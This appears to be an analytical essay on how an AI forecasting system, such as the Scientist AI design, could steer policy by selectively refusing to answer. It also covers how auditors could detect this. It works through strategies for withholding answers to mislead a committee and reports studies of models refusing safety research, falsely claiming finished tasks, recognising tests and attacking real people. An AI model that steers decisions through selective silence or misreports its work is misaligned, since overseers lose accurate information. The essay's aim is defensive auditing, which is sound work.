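Laboratory experiments also support Dye's explanation. Hagenbach and Saucet cite two earlier ones, by King and Wallin (1991) and by Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), in which unravelling failed more often when the sender was less likely to have any information.

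In the three versions for which Farina and colleagues describe the groups in detail, between 9% and 18% of senders avoided showing favourable balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people, and they earned less as a result. This finding is more encouraging, but it probably doesn't carry over to AI. A designer cannot assume that a predictor with a policy preference would be similarly reluctant to mislead.

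### Which silences a steering predictor would choose

A regulator might require the predictor to answer at least eight of every ten questions, but the steering predictor in the example already does. Even a quota of nine would allow the single refusal that lowers the mean to 0.233. Farina and colleagues make the same criticism of mandatory disclosure, which sets how much a sender must reveal but not what. Requiring more answers did help receivers in their model, but only a quota of ten would protect this committee, and that would abolish the refusal rule.

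Within any quota on refusals, the predictor would do best to withhold high estimates on questions that an honest rule might well have excluded. Five refusals about biological weapons would attract much more attention than one about biological weapons and one about power grids, each justified by a plausible claim that answering would alarm the public.

A predictor could also withhold forecasts about policies rather than risks. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a decision-maker with two options, one with a 50% chance of a good outcome and one with a 25% chance. A predictor that earns points for accuracy does better if the decision-maker picks the second option, because its outcome is easier to predict. The predictor can cause that choice by falsely giving the first option a 20% chance. Refusing to forecast the first option could have the same effect without a lie, if the decision-maker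 considers only options with a forecast.

The predictor may not need to refuse everyone. Suppose five committee members each ask the ten questions separately. Two have already decided to vote against new rules, and the other three will vote according to the mean they receive. If the predictor answers all of those three members' questions, the rules pass by 3 to 2. If it refuses one of them a single 0.40 question, that member sees a mean of 0.233 and votes against the rules, which then fail. An auditor would find one refusal among 50 questions, and the predictor could excuse it on the grounds that answering a swing voter influences policy more than answering a researcher.

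The predictor could also steer policy by choosing whom to answer. It could give all ten answers privately to a trade association that opposes new rules, on the ground that a private answer influences few people. The association would then quote only the five low ones.

A predictor could also steer policy by choosing when to answer. Suppose the committee asks every month for six months and acts the first time it sees a mean of at least 0.24. If the true mean is equally likely to fall on either side of that figure each month, independently of other months, an honest predictor that always answers has a 1 − 0.5⁶ (about 98%) chance of triggering action. A predictor that answers only in the low months never triggers it, provided the committee treats a missed month as a reason to wait. Real risk estimates change slowly, so the difference would be smaller in practice. The refusals would again be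 easy to justify, because a forecast has the most influence just before a vote. The predictor could even answer the refused questions a month after the vote, which would leave few gaps in its annual record.

Finally, a predictor that prefers new rules can withhold low answers from a committee that assumes refusals hide high ones. Suppose a second committee has a threshold of 0.30 and has learned to enter 0.40 for every refusal. The true answers are the same as before, with a mean of 0.25, so it should not act. If the predictor withholds two of the 0.10 answers, the committee calculates (2.3 + 0.8)/10 = 0.31 and acts. If it had averaged only the published answers, it would have got 0.2875 and not acted. Always assuming the worst therefore protects against a predictor that withholds high answers to make the risk look low, but it lets a predictor that prefers new rules raise the estimate by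 withholding low ones.

For the same reason, unravelling works only if readers know the direction of the preference. Suppose the first committee is sure that the two refusals it received were deliberate, but thinks the predictor is as likely to favour new rules as to oppose them. Each refusal is then equally likely to hide an answer of 0.10 or 0.40, so the committee counts it as 0.25. The mean comes to 0.22, and the committee does nothing despite its suspicion. Someone designing a predictor is unlikely to know the direction of a hidden preference in advance, so this uncertainty is more realistic than the knowledge the 1981 argument requires.

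### Exposed and protected decisions

Selective silence works best when a rule requires action once an estimated risk reaches a stated threshold and the estimate is close to that threshold. If the committee's threshold were 0.15, the predictor would have to withhold all five high answers to bring the mean below it, since withholding four would leave the mean at exactly 0.15. A decision that rests on many kinds of evidence is harder to change with one or two refusals.

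The other main factor is whether anyone else can supply the missing answers. In the example, the committee would act if outside forecasts for the two refused questions averaged at least 0.35. The true answers are 0.40, so the outside forecasts could be too low by 0.05 on average and still correct the result.

By this standard, the most exposed decisions are probably those that depend on confidential information, such as whether a company may release a model after private safety tests, or whether its security is good enough for a more capable model. Outsiders can't forecast these well because they haven't seen the test results. Emergency decisions, such as whether to order a shutdown after an incident, are also exposed because there is no time to get a second opinion. In both cases the harm is rare or distant, so experience does little to reveal a bias.

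The predictor's silence has less influence on questions about public events, because other forecasts are available. If it refuses to forecast the licensing law, the government office can consult betting markets, forecasting platforms, lobbyists and its own legislative staff. The same goes for chip production, electricity demand and elections. Serious AI accidents fall in between. Outsiders can forecast them, but their forecasts may well disagree by more than the 0.05 the committee can tolerate.

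Other forecasts help only if they are independent. A second predictor built on the same model might have the same preference and refuse the same questions. Human forecasters who start from the first predictor's published answers would have the same gaps, and could make them worse by treating a mean of 0.2125 as typical of the whole field.

Hudson proposes making predictors compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A policy change that makes the world easier to predict raises every predictor's accuracy equally, so none gains from causing it. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then identify and take the option it prefers. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision.

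The scheme removes a motive to steer that comes from the accuracy score, but it doesn't penalise silence. When every predictor answers honestly, each has an expected score of zero. If a refusal also scores zero, a predictor with some other reason to steer loses nothing by refusing. In that case, the competitor's published answer protects the committee.

The indirect questions that get around a refusal also help protect against selective silence. A committee that suspects such silence could ask about the consequences of each accident, or split the question by cases, and calculate the missing 0.40 itself. A designer who blocks all of these routes keeps dangerous answers from people who should not have them, but also removes one of the committee's few ways to find out what the predictor withheld.

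## Whether the published safety argument for Scientist AI covers silence

The steering predictor in the committee example began with a preference about AI policy. In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published an argument that training is very unlikely to give Scientist AI's Predictor hidden aims that lead to serious harm. They focus on the danger of a Predictor that lets harmful answers through. Their argument also covers some cases where the system withholds useful answers, but not all.

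### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariance means that training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what would happen once people used its answers. For example, the developers may not deploy several versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because a version could do well by pushing events toward its own forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares such a version to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil.

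Training may still penalise the Predictor for wrongly forecasting what its answers would cause, but not for the outcome itself.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If every future in which a certain fair coin lands heads is swapped with the matching future in which it lands tails, the past and the prior probabilities stay the same, so training should treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. A process that favoured Predictors whose answers brought about heads would violate the requirement.

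The test doesn't rule out every kind of steering. In one example from the safety argument, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast affects the odds. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally toward −5. But it could steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

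The argument covers harms that require many or very large errors in safety judgments. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each of 100 turns, a player choosing at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

In the June paper, Bengio and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks. They suppose that seriously harming one healthy user takes 100 wrong "safe" verdicts, so harming 100 users takes 10,000. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

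Training could still favour the rare dangerous Predictors by accident. To deal with this, Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

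Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at no more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, so it has the same upper limit. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion in each band were dangerous initially and training multiplied that share by up to 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

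Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either quantity directly. They expect R_shell to be small because harmful coordination is rare, and C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal toward it. The algebra would work for any set of Predictors defined as dangerous, but each set would have its own two quantities and need its own reasons for thinking them small.

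### Errors toward release and errors toward silence

The reasons in the June paper concern underestimates of harm, whereas steering by silence takes overestimates.

| | Error toward release | Error toward silence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's mistake | Underestimates the harm of an answer | Overestimates the harm of an answer |
| Result | A harmful answer goes out | A useful answer is missing |
| Errors needed | Many, or very large ones, for the harms the paper considers | One, in the committee example |
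| Later evidence | People may see the harm | Nobody sees what release would have done |

In that example, losing any one of the five 0.40 answers stops the committee from acting. If the Predictor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each of those five and releases the others, the chance that it blocks at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

That would be an accident, and similar accidents would remove low answers too. The chance that a Predictor would steer 50 such decisions in the same direction through independent errors is about 0.05⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁵. The rarity argument therefore applies to sustained steering by silence much as it does to sustained deception, but it has little bearing on a single close decision.

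Independence between errors matters a great deal here, because a single exaggerated belief, that alarming figures cause panic, would make a Predictor overestimate the harm of every alarming answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem in an appendix, where they note that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the relevant errors align with changes that barely affect the loss.

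The same appendix gives a reason to expect few underestimates at the start of training. Designers can initialise the network so that its probabilities are near 0.5, far above the low values that would make a harmful answer look safe. This initialisation doesn't help prevent silence. If the system withheld every answer whose predicted probability of harm exceeded a small fixed threshold, a Predictor that started near 0.5 would at first withhold everything. The Guardrail instead compares the risk after release with the risk after refusal. If both estimates are near 0.5, their difference is near zero and the system releases the answer, so the initialisation doesn't guard against underestimates either.

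### Measuring danger against a system that always refuses

Definition 5.15 sets out what makes a Predictor dangerous. It compares the whole deployed system with one that returns "noprediction" to every question. In outline, the score is

a(Q) = log-odds of H if guarded Predictor Q is deployed − log-odds of H if the system always refuses

where H is the named harm. The probabilities come from the Bayesian posterior, so a Predictor cannot improve its score by misjudging its own effects. It counts as dangerous if the score exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose.

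Suppose H is a serious AI accident that has a 2% chance of happening if the system always refuses. The table shows four possible systems with invented numbers.

| Deployed system | Risk of an accident | Change in log-odds from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 2% | 0 |
| Publishes every answer honestly | 1% | −0.7 |
| Withholds warnings, and its other answers change nothing | 2% | 0 |
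| Withholds warnings, and its other answers make people careless | 3% | +0.4 |

With A_safe at 0.2, only the last system is dangerous. The definition therefore covers one form of selective silence, in which the Predictor gives reassuring answers but withholds the warnings that would have balanced them. The score depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't matter that the Predictor withheld the warnings because it overestimated their harm.

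The per-answer Guardrail could miss this case even if its estimates were accurate. If each of eight reassuring answers raises the log-odds of an accident by 0.05, each stays below a threshold of 0.1, but together they raise the log-odds by about 0.4. Bengio and colleagues point out that individually acceptable releases can add up like this. They therefore assume separately that the guarded system would stay within A_safe if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, and they say designers must check this assumption for each deployment.

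The third system falls outside the definition. Its silence doubles the risk compared with honest answering, yet it scores the same as a system that never answers. A warning that would have prevented an accident does not affect the score if the system never gives it. A Predictor could even raise the risk to about 2.4%, slightly higher than under constant refusal, before it crossed the limit of 0.2.

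Always refusing is a sensible baseline for judging whether deploying the predictor is worse than having none. It is less suitable for a government that relies on the predictor and wants to know what it is missing. Using this baseline matches the assumption in Remark 5.10 that withholding is the conservative option.

The definition also leaves out every harm other than H. If the designers name only financial panic as H, the score does not count an accident that a withheld warning would have prevented, even if reassuring answers made the accident more likely.

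### One-sided silence from an honest predictor

A Predictor with no preference and no errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose the named harm is a financial panic, and the committee asks its ten questions about AI accidents. Publishing a risk of 0.40 would raise the chance of panic from 1.1% to 1.3%, while publishing 0.10 would leave it unchanged. That increase is 0.17 in log-odds, so a Guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 0.1 withholds all five high answers and releases all five low ones. The published answers average 0.10, and the committee does nothing.

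Each estimate in this example is correct, so the Predictor's loss is zero. The silence is one-sided because the Guardrail's decision depends on the answer. For example, it withheld short AI timelines and released long ones.

If the designers had named a serious AI accident as the harm instead, the bias could be in the opposite direction. The Guardrail would pass warnings that made companies more careful but might withhold low estimates that encouraged carelessness. The committee would then see a mean of 0.40. In this example, the choice of harm would determine which answers the committee saw. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to people and call it an important and very difficult normative question.

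### How far the replies reach

Bengio and colleagues have good replies to the suggestion that a Predictor might exaggerate harm in order to stay silent. One is that the training objective penalises overestimates as well as underestimates, since the loss is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. With enough computation the Predictor should approach the posterior, and silence caused by dishonest estimates should disappear. Even before then, this reply is strong against large or widespread exaggerations.

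The argument is weaker against small overstatements of risk near the Guardrail's threshold. In an earlier example, overstating a 1.19% risk as 1.22% was enough to block an answer. Under a standard logarithmic loss, that error adds about 0.000004 to an expected loss of about 0.065 on the question. Telling from outcomes alone whether the risk is 1.19% or 1.22% would take about 500,000 comparable releases.

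Training would penalize an underestimate of the same size just as lightly, but the underestimate's effects are more limited, because it only lets through an answer that would otherwise have narrowly failed the test. An overestimate of that size can block a warning, however important, because the test doesn't include the other harms the warning would prevent.

Another of the paper's accuracy results, on "epistemic caution", does not help here because it concerns only cases where the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. A Predictor that gave a probability of 0.3 to a harm whose true posterior was 0.01 would not violate it, although the training objective would penalise the error. The margins and abstentions that Bengio and colleagues recommend for uncertain cases also favour silence.

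In the 2025 talk, Bengio treated the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown, and accepted a related asymmetry. At worst, Bengio said, the system might fail to reveal information it has, but its confident answers would be trustworthy given enough data and computation. Bengio considered this sufficient for safety because people can reject any action the system does not confidently rate as safe. That works well for vetting an AI agent's actions, but less well when people are waiting for a warning and will carry on as before if none arrives.

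The reply based on consequence-invariance applies equally to silence and deception. Training would not reward a Predictor for blocking a law through its refusals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, state that the design removes incentives to conceal information in order to bring about a preferred outcome. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the preference in the committee example would arise.

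Removing the reward does not rule out such a preference. In the discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems generalise better than collections of simple rules. The other side replies that ordinary predictors are fitted to past observations and extrapolate from them, which does not require an agent. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden agent in the network would still have to make coordinated errors, which their bound covers. This answer is more convincing if the agent's plan requires 10,000 errors than if it requires two.

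An earlier version of the June paper described the Predictor as having "no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The July revision says it "is given no stake". The newer wording is more careful because it describes what training supplies and leaves open what the network might acquire by accident.

Later training runs could also correct underestimates of harm more readily than overestimates. The design allows the next dataset to include records of what happened after the system released earlier answers. When the system releases an answer because the Predictor underestimated its harm, those records may show the damage. When it withholds an answer because the Predictor overestimated the harm, no record shows that releasing it would have been safe. Overestimates could therefore persist even if the Predictor has no preference for them. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial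 situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This could correct some overestimates, provided that people react similarly to real warnings.

Requirement 5.19 is the reply most relevant to refusals. Under it, every choice the Scaffold makes, including whether to release an answer, must follow explicit, audited criteria. This prevents anyone from hiding a political preference in the Scaffold's code. It would also help when the Predictor is honest, because an auditor who saw financial panic named as the harm could foresee that the system would withhold alarming answers.

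The requirement covers the criteria but does not guarantee that the estimates used in them are accurate. "Withhold if the rise in log-odds is at least 0.1" is an explicit rule, and the Scaffold follows it correctly even when the Predictor has exaggerated the rise. The criteria that Bengio and colleagues accept include quantities derived from the Predictor's own harm estimates. The requirement also does not oblige the auditor to compare the withheld answers with the published ones.

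The design includes a further check on the estimates. Its Explainer, a component that proposes reasons in ordinary language, can show which statements a prediction relies on, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. An auditor could reject a harm estimate based on absurd reasons. But "an alarming figure may cause panic" is a reasonable explanation for many honest refusals, so to catch a dishonest one that gives the same reason, the auditor would have to notice that the Predictor had slightly overstated the effect.

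### Responses to the paper

Most published commentary on the argument comes from Bengio and LawZero. *The Case for Scientist AI* concludes that the training "does not produce a schemer". In announcing the paper, LawZero more cautiously describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. None of these publications discusses withheld warnings.

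Lu and Bengio come closest to a remedy. They describe a guardrail that estimates an action's likely benefits as well as its harms, and they add independent verifiers around the Predictor. In their example, the Predictor estimates both the chance that a software patch will fix a vulnerability and the chance that it will interrupt an essential service. If the Scaffold weighed answers the same way, it could count preventing an accident as a reason to release a warning. The June paper's formula for withholding an answer has no term for such benefits.

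Nobody can yet settle these questions by examining a finished system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction in November 2026.

### Could the theorem cover silence?

The algebra of Theorem 5.26 works for any set of Predictors, so someone could add a second definition of danger aimed at silence. For example, a Predictor could count as dangerous if its extra refusals, compared with those of an honest Predictor behind the same Guardrail, raised the risk of a serious accident by more than some limit. A perfectly honest Predictor would score zero. The bound would then cover dishonest silence, but anyone defending the argument would need new reasons to think R_shell is small, since a few modest overestimates might exceed the limit.

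A broader definition of a dangerous Predictor would compare the system with one that published every answer. It would also cover the honest Predictor that withheld all five warnings because of the risk of panic. But training aims to produce that Predictor, so better training would be more likely to produce a Predictor that counts as dangerous, and the bound could not be small. To prevent that kind of silence, the designers would have to change the named harm or the Guardrail's rule.

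## Testing a deployed predictor for selective silence

The published safety argument leaves room for selective silence, so anyone who relies on a deployed predictor has to look for it in the system's behaviour. Accuracy scores don't help, because every published forecast can be correct. An auditor has to study the refusals, in five steps:

1. Ask matched questions that differ only in which way the answer points.
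2. Compare how often the predictor refuses each version.
3. Have the Scaffold store a sealed answer at every refusal, and open it after the event resolves.
4. Have the Scaffold release the answer anyway for a random share of refusals.
5. Publish a log of refusals.

Any user can ask matched questions and compare the refusal rates. Sealed answers, forced answers and a complete log need the operator's cooperation.

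### Matched questions

Suppose the auditor invents a safety-test record for a new AI model and asks the predictor how likely a serious accident is within a year of the model's release. In one version of the record, the model bypassed its controls in 3 of 100 trials, and in the other it did so in 30. The topic, wording, asker and audience stay the same. A refusal rule that uses only these public features should refuse both versions equally often, so if the predictor systematically refuses one more than the other, something else is affecting its decision.

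Under a harm trigger, a difference can be legitimate because the rule takes the answer into account. An honest Guardrail with financial panic as its named harm will refuse the alarming version more often. A high accident risk is alarming and also favours new rules. To tell legitimate refusals from a preference about policy, the auditor therefore needs a second set of questions in which alarming answers count against new rules, such as how much the rules would cost companies.

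| What drives the refusals | Accident risks withheld | Cost estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding alarming figures | High | High |
| Opposing new rules | High | Low |
| Favouring new rules | Low | High |

A third set of questions, on a subject unrelated to AI such as shipping accidents, serves as a control. If the predictor withholds high shipping risks as often as high AI risks, AI policy is probably not the reason for its silence.

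The auditor can also apply the operator's refusal rule to harm estimates from independent forecasters. If the predictor refused a question that the rule would allow under those estimates, the refusal deserves a closer look, although the independent estimates may be the wrong ones.

### How many questions the comparison needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the refusal rates for the two versions and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of questions in each group is

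n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For refusal rates of 14% and 34%, the numerator is about 2.81 and the denominator is 0.04, so the auditor needs about 70 questions per group. Detecting a smaller difference requires many more questions.

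| Refusal rates | Questions per group |
|---|---|
| 14% and 34% | 70 |
| 14% and 24% | 240 |
| 14% and 19% | 860 |

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated. Matching can reduce the required sample size, because the auditor can compare the two versions of each question directly. If the predictor refuses only the alarming version in 24% of pairs and only the reassuring version in 4%, about 53 pairs are enough.

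Repeating a question adds much less information than writing a new one. If an auditor asks 14 questions five times each, and replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the 70 replies carry about as much information as 17 separate questions. Comparing 20 topics at the 5% level will also produce about one false alarm on average, so the auditor should name the main comparison in advance.

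A predictor that stays silent only at decisive moments could pass any test based on its overall refusal rate, because refusing to answer one swing voter's question out of 50 barely changes that rate.

### Refusals of AI safety research

Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models. The most relevant for AI policy come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the results of any software the assistant ran. The researchers varied the research's purpose and method, whether the work would change the tested model itself, and whether a user was present.

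Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example when its purpose was to reduce a model's autonomy, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seldom refused. The refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research. When Souly and colleagues replaced the safety goals with ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics, the first two models refused much less often.

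The models' stated reasons for refusing included that self-preservation is sometimes valid and that an AI should not help train itself without human oversight. But telling them that the research concerned a different model made no overall difference to refusals. This somewhat weakens the explanation that they were simply protecting themselves, though a model might still expect the other model to replace it.

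The test caused some of the refusals. The model playing the user was instructed to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worse. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. Removing the pressure to find misbehaviour lowered refusals for Sonnet 4.5 but slightly raised them for the Opus 4.5 preview. An auditor who lets a model write the matched questions should therefore check that they are still equivalent.

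Some refusals were also easy to miss. When working without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often reported finishing tasks they had not attempted. After two or three reminders, they sometimes did the work.

By April 2026 the pattern had almost disappeared. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* used 297 scenarios and found almost no refusals from Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview. A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so an operator who updates a predictor needs to repeat the audit.

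Evidence on later models comes from a somewhat different task. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to build experiments that might harm the welfare of other AI models, if such systems have any. The models sometimes refused, and sometimes complied but added protections nobody had requested. In 29% of its experiments built around impossible tasks, Opus 4.8 gave the subject a way to leave. GPT-5.5 did so in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%.

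Expressions of concern and added protections were more common when the user described the work as AI welfare research than as safety research. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would miss these changes. The equivalent for a predictor would be answering a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

Outside auditors also depend on companies for access to their models. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined to submit that model to the UK's AISI before its release in September 2026, although similar US organisations received access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would be unable to test new models from either company. A government that plans to rely on a predictor could make auditor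 access a condition of using it.

### Refusals of political requests

The closest published example of matched questions is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It used seven request templates and changed only the place and the target, which was a leader or institution. Five of the ten places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board used four targets in each place, ran each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

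When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones, though individual models differed widely.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
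| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused far more of the requests about permissive places than Llama 4 Maverick did, but it refused both groups of requests at almost the same rate. The overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether refusals favour one side.

The Oversight Board sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so the models were not applying the laws of the user's own country. The Board could not establish what caused the refusals, which may have been the training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Legal restrictions don't fully explain them, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

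The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most requests for a flyer against Turkey's president and once wrote that its policy applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. An auditor should therefore compare what a system does across cases and give little weight to the reasons it gives.

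Equal refusal rates do not prove neutrality. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions on leaders and governments, the models refused 41% of the time for both the permissive and the restrictive governments. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often citing the danger to protesters. A predictor could similarly slant the answers it does give, so the auditor has to score those separately for accuracy.

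In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

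All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than that between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training data were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more. The Chinese models refused much less often on the thirty questions about less sensitive matters, so a general lack of ability or a general habit of refusing is a less likely explanation for their refusals.

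Pan and Xu think Chinese regulation may be an important factor but say their study cannot prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the country's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. It also has academic origins, which might explain its low refusal rate instead.

These studies show that refusals can depend on the topic and on which side a reply would help. They do not show that any model was trying to influence politics, since training or a company's policy can produce the same pattern. They tested chat models, so they do not measure how a Scientist AI would behave. An audit of Scientist AI would be easier in one respect, because "noprediction" is a fixed symbol that anyone can count. Chat models sometimes dodge a request without openly declining it, and the Board defined refusal and built a classifier separately for each of its seven templates.

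### Systems that recognise a test

A predictor that could distinguish an auditor's questions from real ones might refuse evenly during the test and selectively afterwards. Language models often mention that they might be in a test. In the AISI scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In the April tests, every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when UK AISI asked it to. The near-absence of refusals in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is therefore weaker evidence of how they behave in real use than it seems.

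One-sided refusals during a test are evidence of selective silence even if the predictor appears to believe it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

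Auditors can check how far to trust a clean result by trying their methods on systems with known faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag two harmless ones. Auditors could test a silence audit the same way, by training some predictors to withhold high risk estimates and leaving others honest. However, the sabotaging models were not trained in concealment, so the result is weaker evidence that an audit would catch a system that hides its preference.

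The problem may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it could not use one test to learn to recognise the next. It might still recognise a test if an invented safety record looks artificial. To reduce this risk, the auditor can take a real question from the log, change the one fact that determines which conclusion the answer supports, and send it through an ordinary account. Sealed and forced answers avoid the problem more completely because they apply to real questions from users.

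### Sealed answers

The Scaffold has the Predictor's estimates before it decides whether to release anything, so it can store the answer to every question before applying the refusal rule. The Predictor then cannot give one estimate for the refusal decision and a different one for the record.

For a self-influenced question, the Scaffold should seal two numbers: the answer it would have published, which shows which outcome the refusal favored, and the event's probability given a refusal, which later events can test. Suppose the Scaffold chose 0.8 for the licensing law and then refused, which left the law's chance at 0.4. If the bill failed, scoring the predictor on the 0.8 would be unfair, because that number was correct only if published.

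The operator can show that nobody has altered a sealed answer by publishing a hash of it, a short code that anyone can recompute once they have the original. But a probability with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so a reader could compute the code for each and find the match. To prevent this, the Scaffold has to append a long random number to the answer before hashing it and keep that number secret until the opening.

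Opening the withheld answers reveals a one-sided pattern with far fewer questions than comparing refusal rates does. The committee's predictor withheld two answers, both high. If it had picked two of the ten questions at random, both answers would have been high 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9), so the result from one committee is weak evidence. With random picks, the chance of the same result in three separate committees is about 1%.

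This comparison needs only the numbers, so an auditor bound to secrecy could make it soon after the committee's decision. Checking that the sealed numbers are honest takes longer, because it requires outcomes. Suppose the predictor seals 0.10 for events whose true probability is 0.40. If the sealed number were right, five or more of 20 such events would happen only 4% of the time. At the true probability, five or more would happen 95% of the time. Twenty refused questions would therefore usually be enough to expose the deception, provided that the events are independent and resolve within a useful time. Questions about accidents over five years take too long to resolve, so the auditor should include some that resolve within months.

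### Forced answers on a random share of refusals

Someone has to release a few of the withheld answers to find out whether releasing them causes the harm that the Guardrail predicted.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of audit on robots in *DreamLedger*. Their robots use a world model, a network that predicts things the sensors cannot yet detect, such as whether the space ahead is free. DreamLedger records how often similar predictions were right. If the record is poor, it does not let the robot rely on the prediction and makes the robot take a closer look.

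A refused prediction normally goes untested because the robot does not act on it. In simulated navigation, Li and colleagues made the robot act on a random 20% or 50% of the predictions the system would have refused. At the two stricter settings in ordinary conditions, these predictions failed 31–34% of the time, compared with 17–21% for the predictions the system allowed. When the researchers added obstacles to one part of each simulated world, the refused predictions failed 50–77% of the time and the allowed ones failed 19–21% of the time. The refusals were justified on average, although about two-thirds of the refused predictions in ordinary conditions would have been correct.

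Random selection also lets the auditor estimate what happens across all refusals. If the Scaffold releases 20% of the answers it would have withheld, the auditor counts each released answer five times. Li and colleagues used this weighting to estimate the failure rate for allowed and refused predictions together. The combined rate was 1 to 5 percentage points higher than the rate for allowed predictions alone in ordinary conditions, and about 12 points higher with the added obstacles.

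This method can expose a predictor's large exaggerations of harm. Suppose the Predictor claims that releasing a certain type of answer raises the risk of a local bank run from 1% to 10%, when the risk actually stays at 1%. If the claim were true, 60 forced releases would be followed by at most one run only about 1% of the time. If it were false, that would happen 88% of the time. Small exaggerations near the Guardrail's threshold would remain undetectable. The method also needs many separate cases, so it cannot test claims about a single worldwide event, such as a major AI accident.

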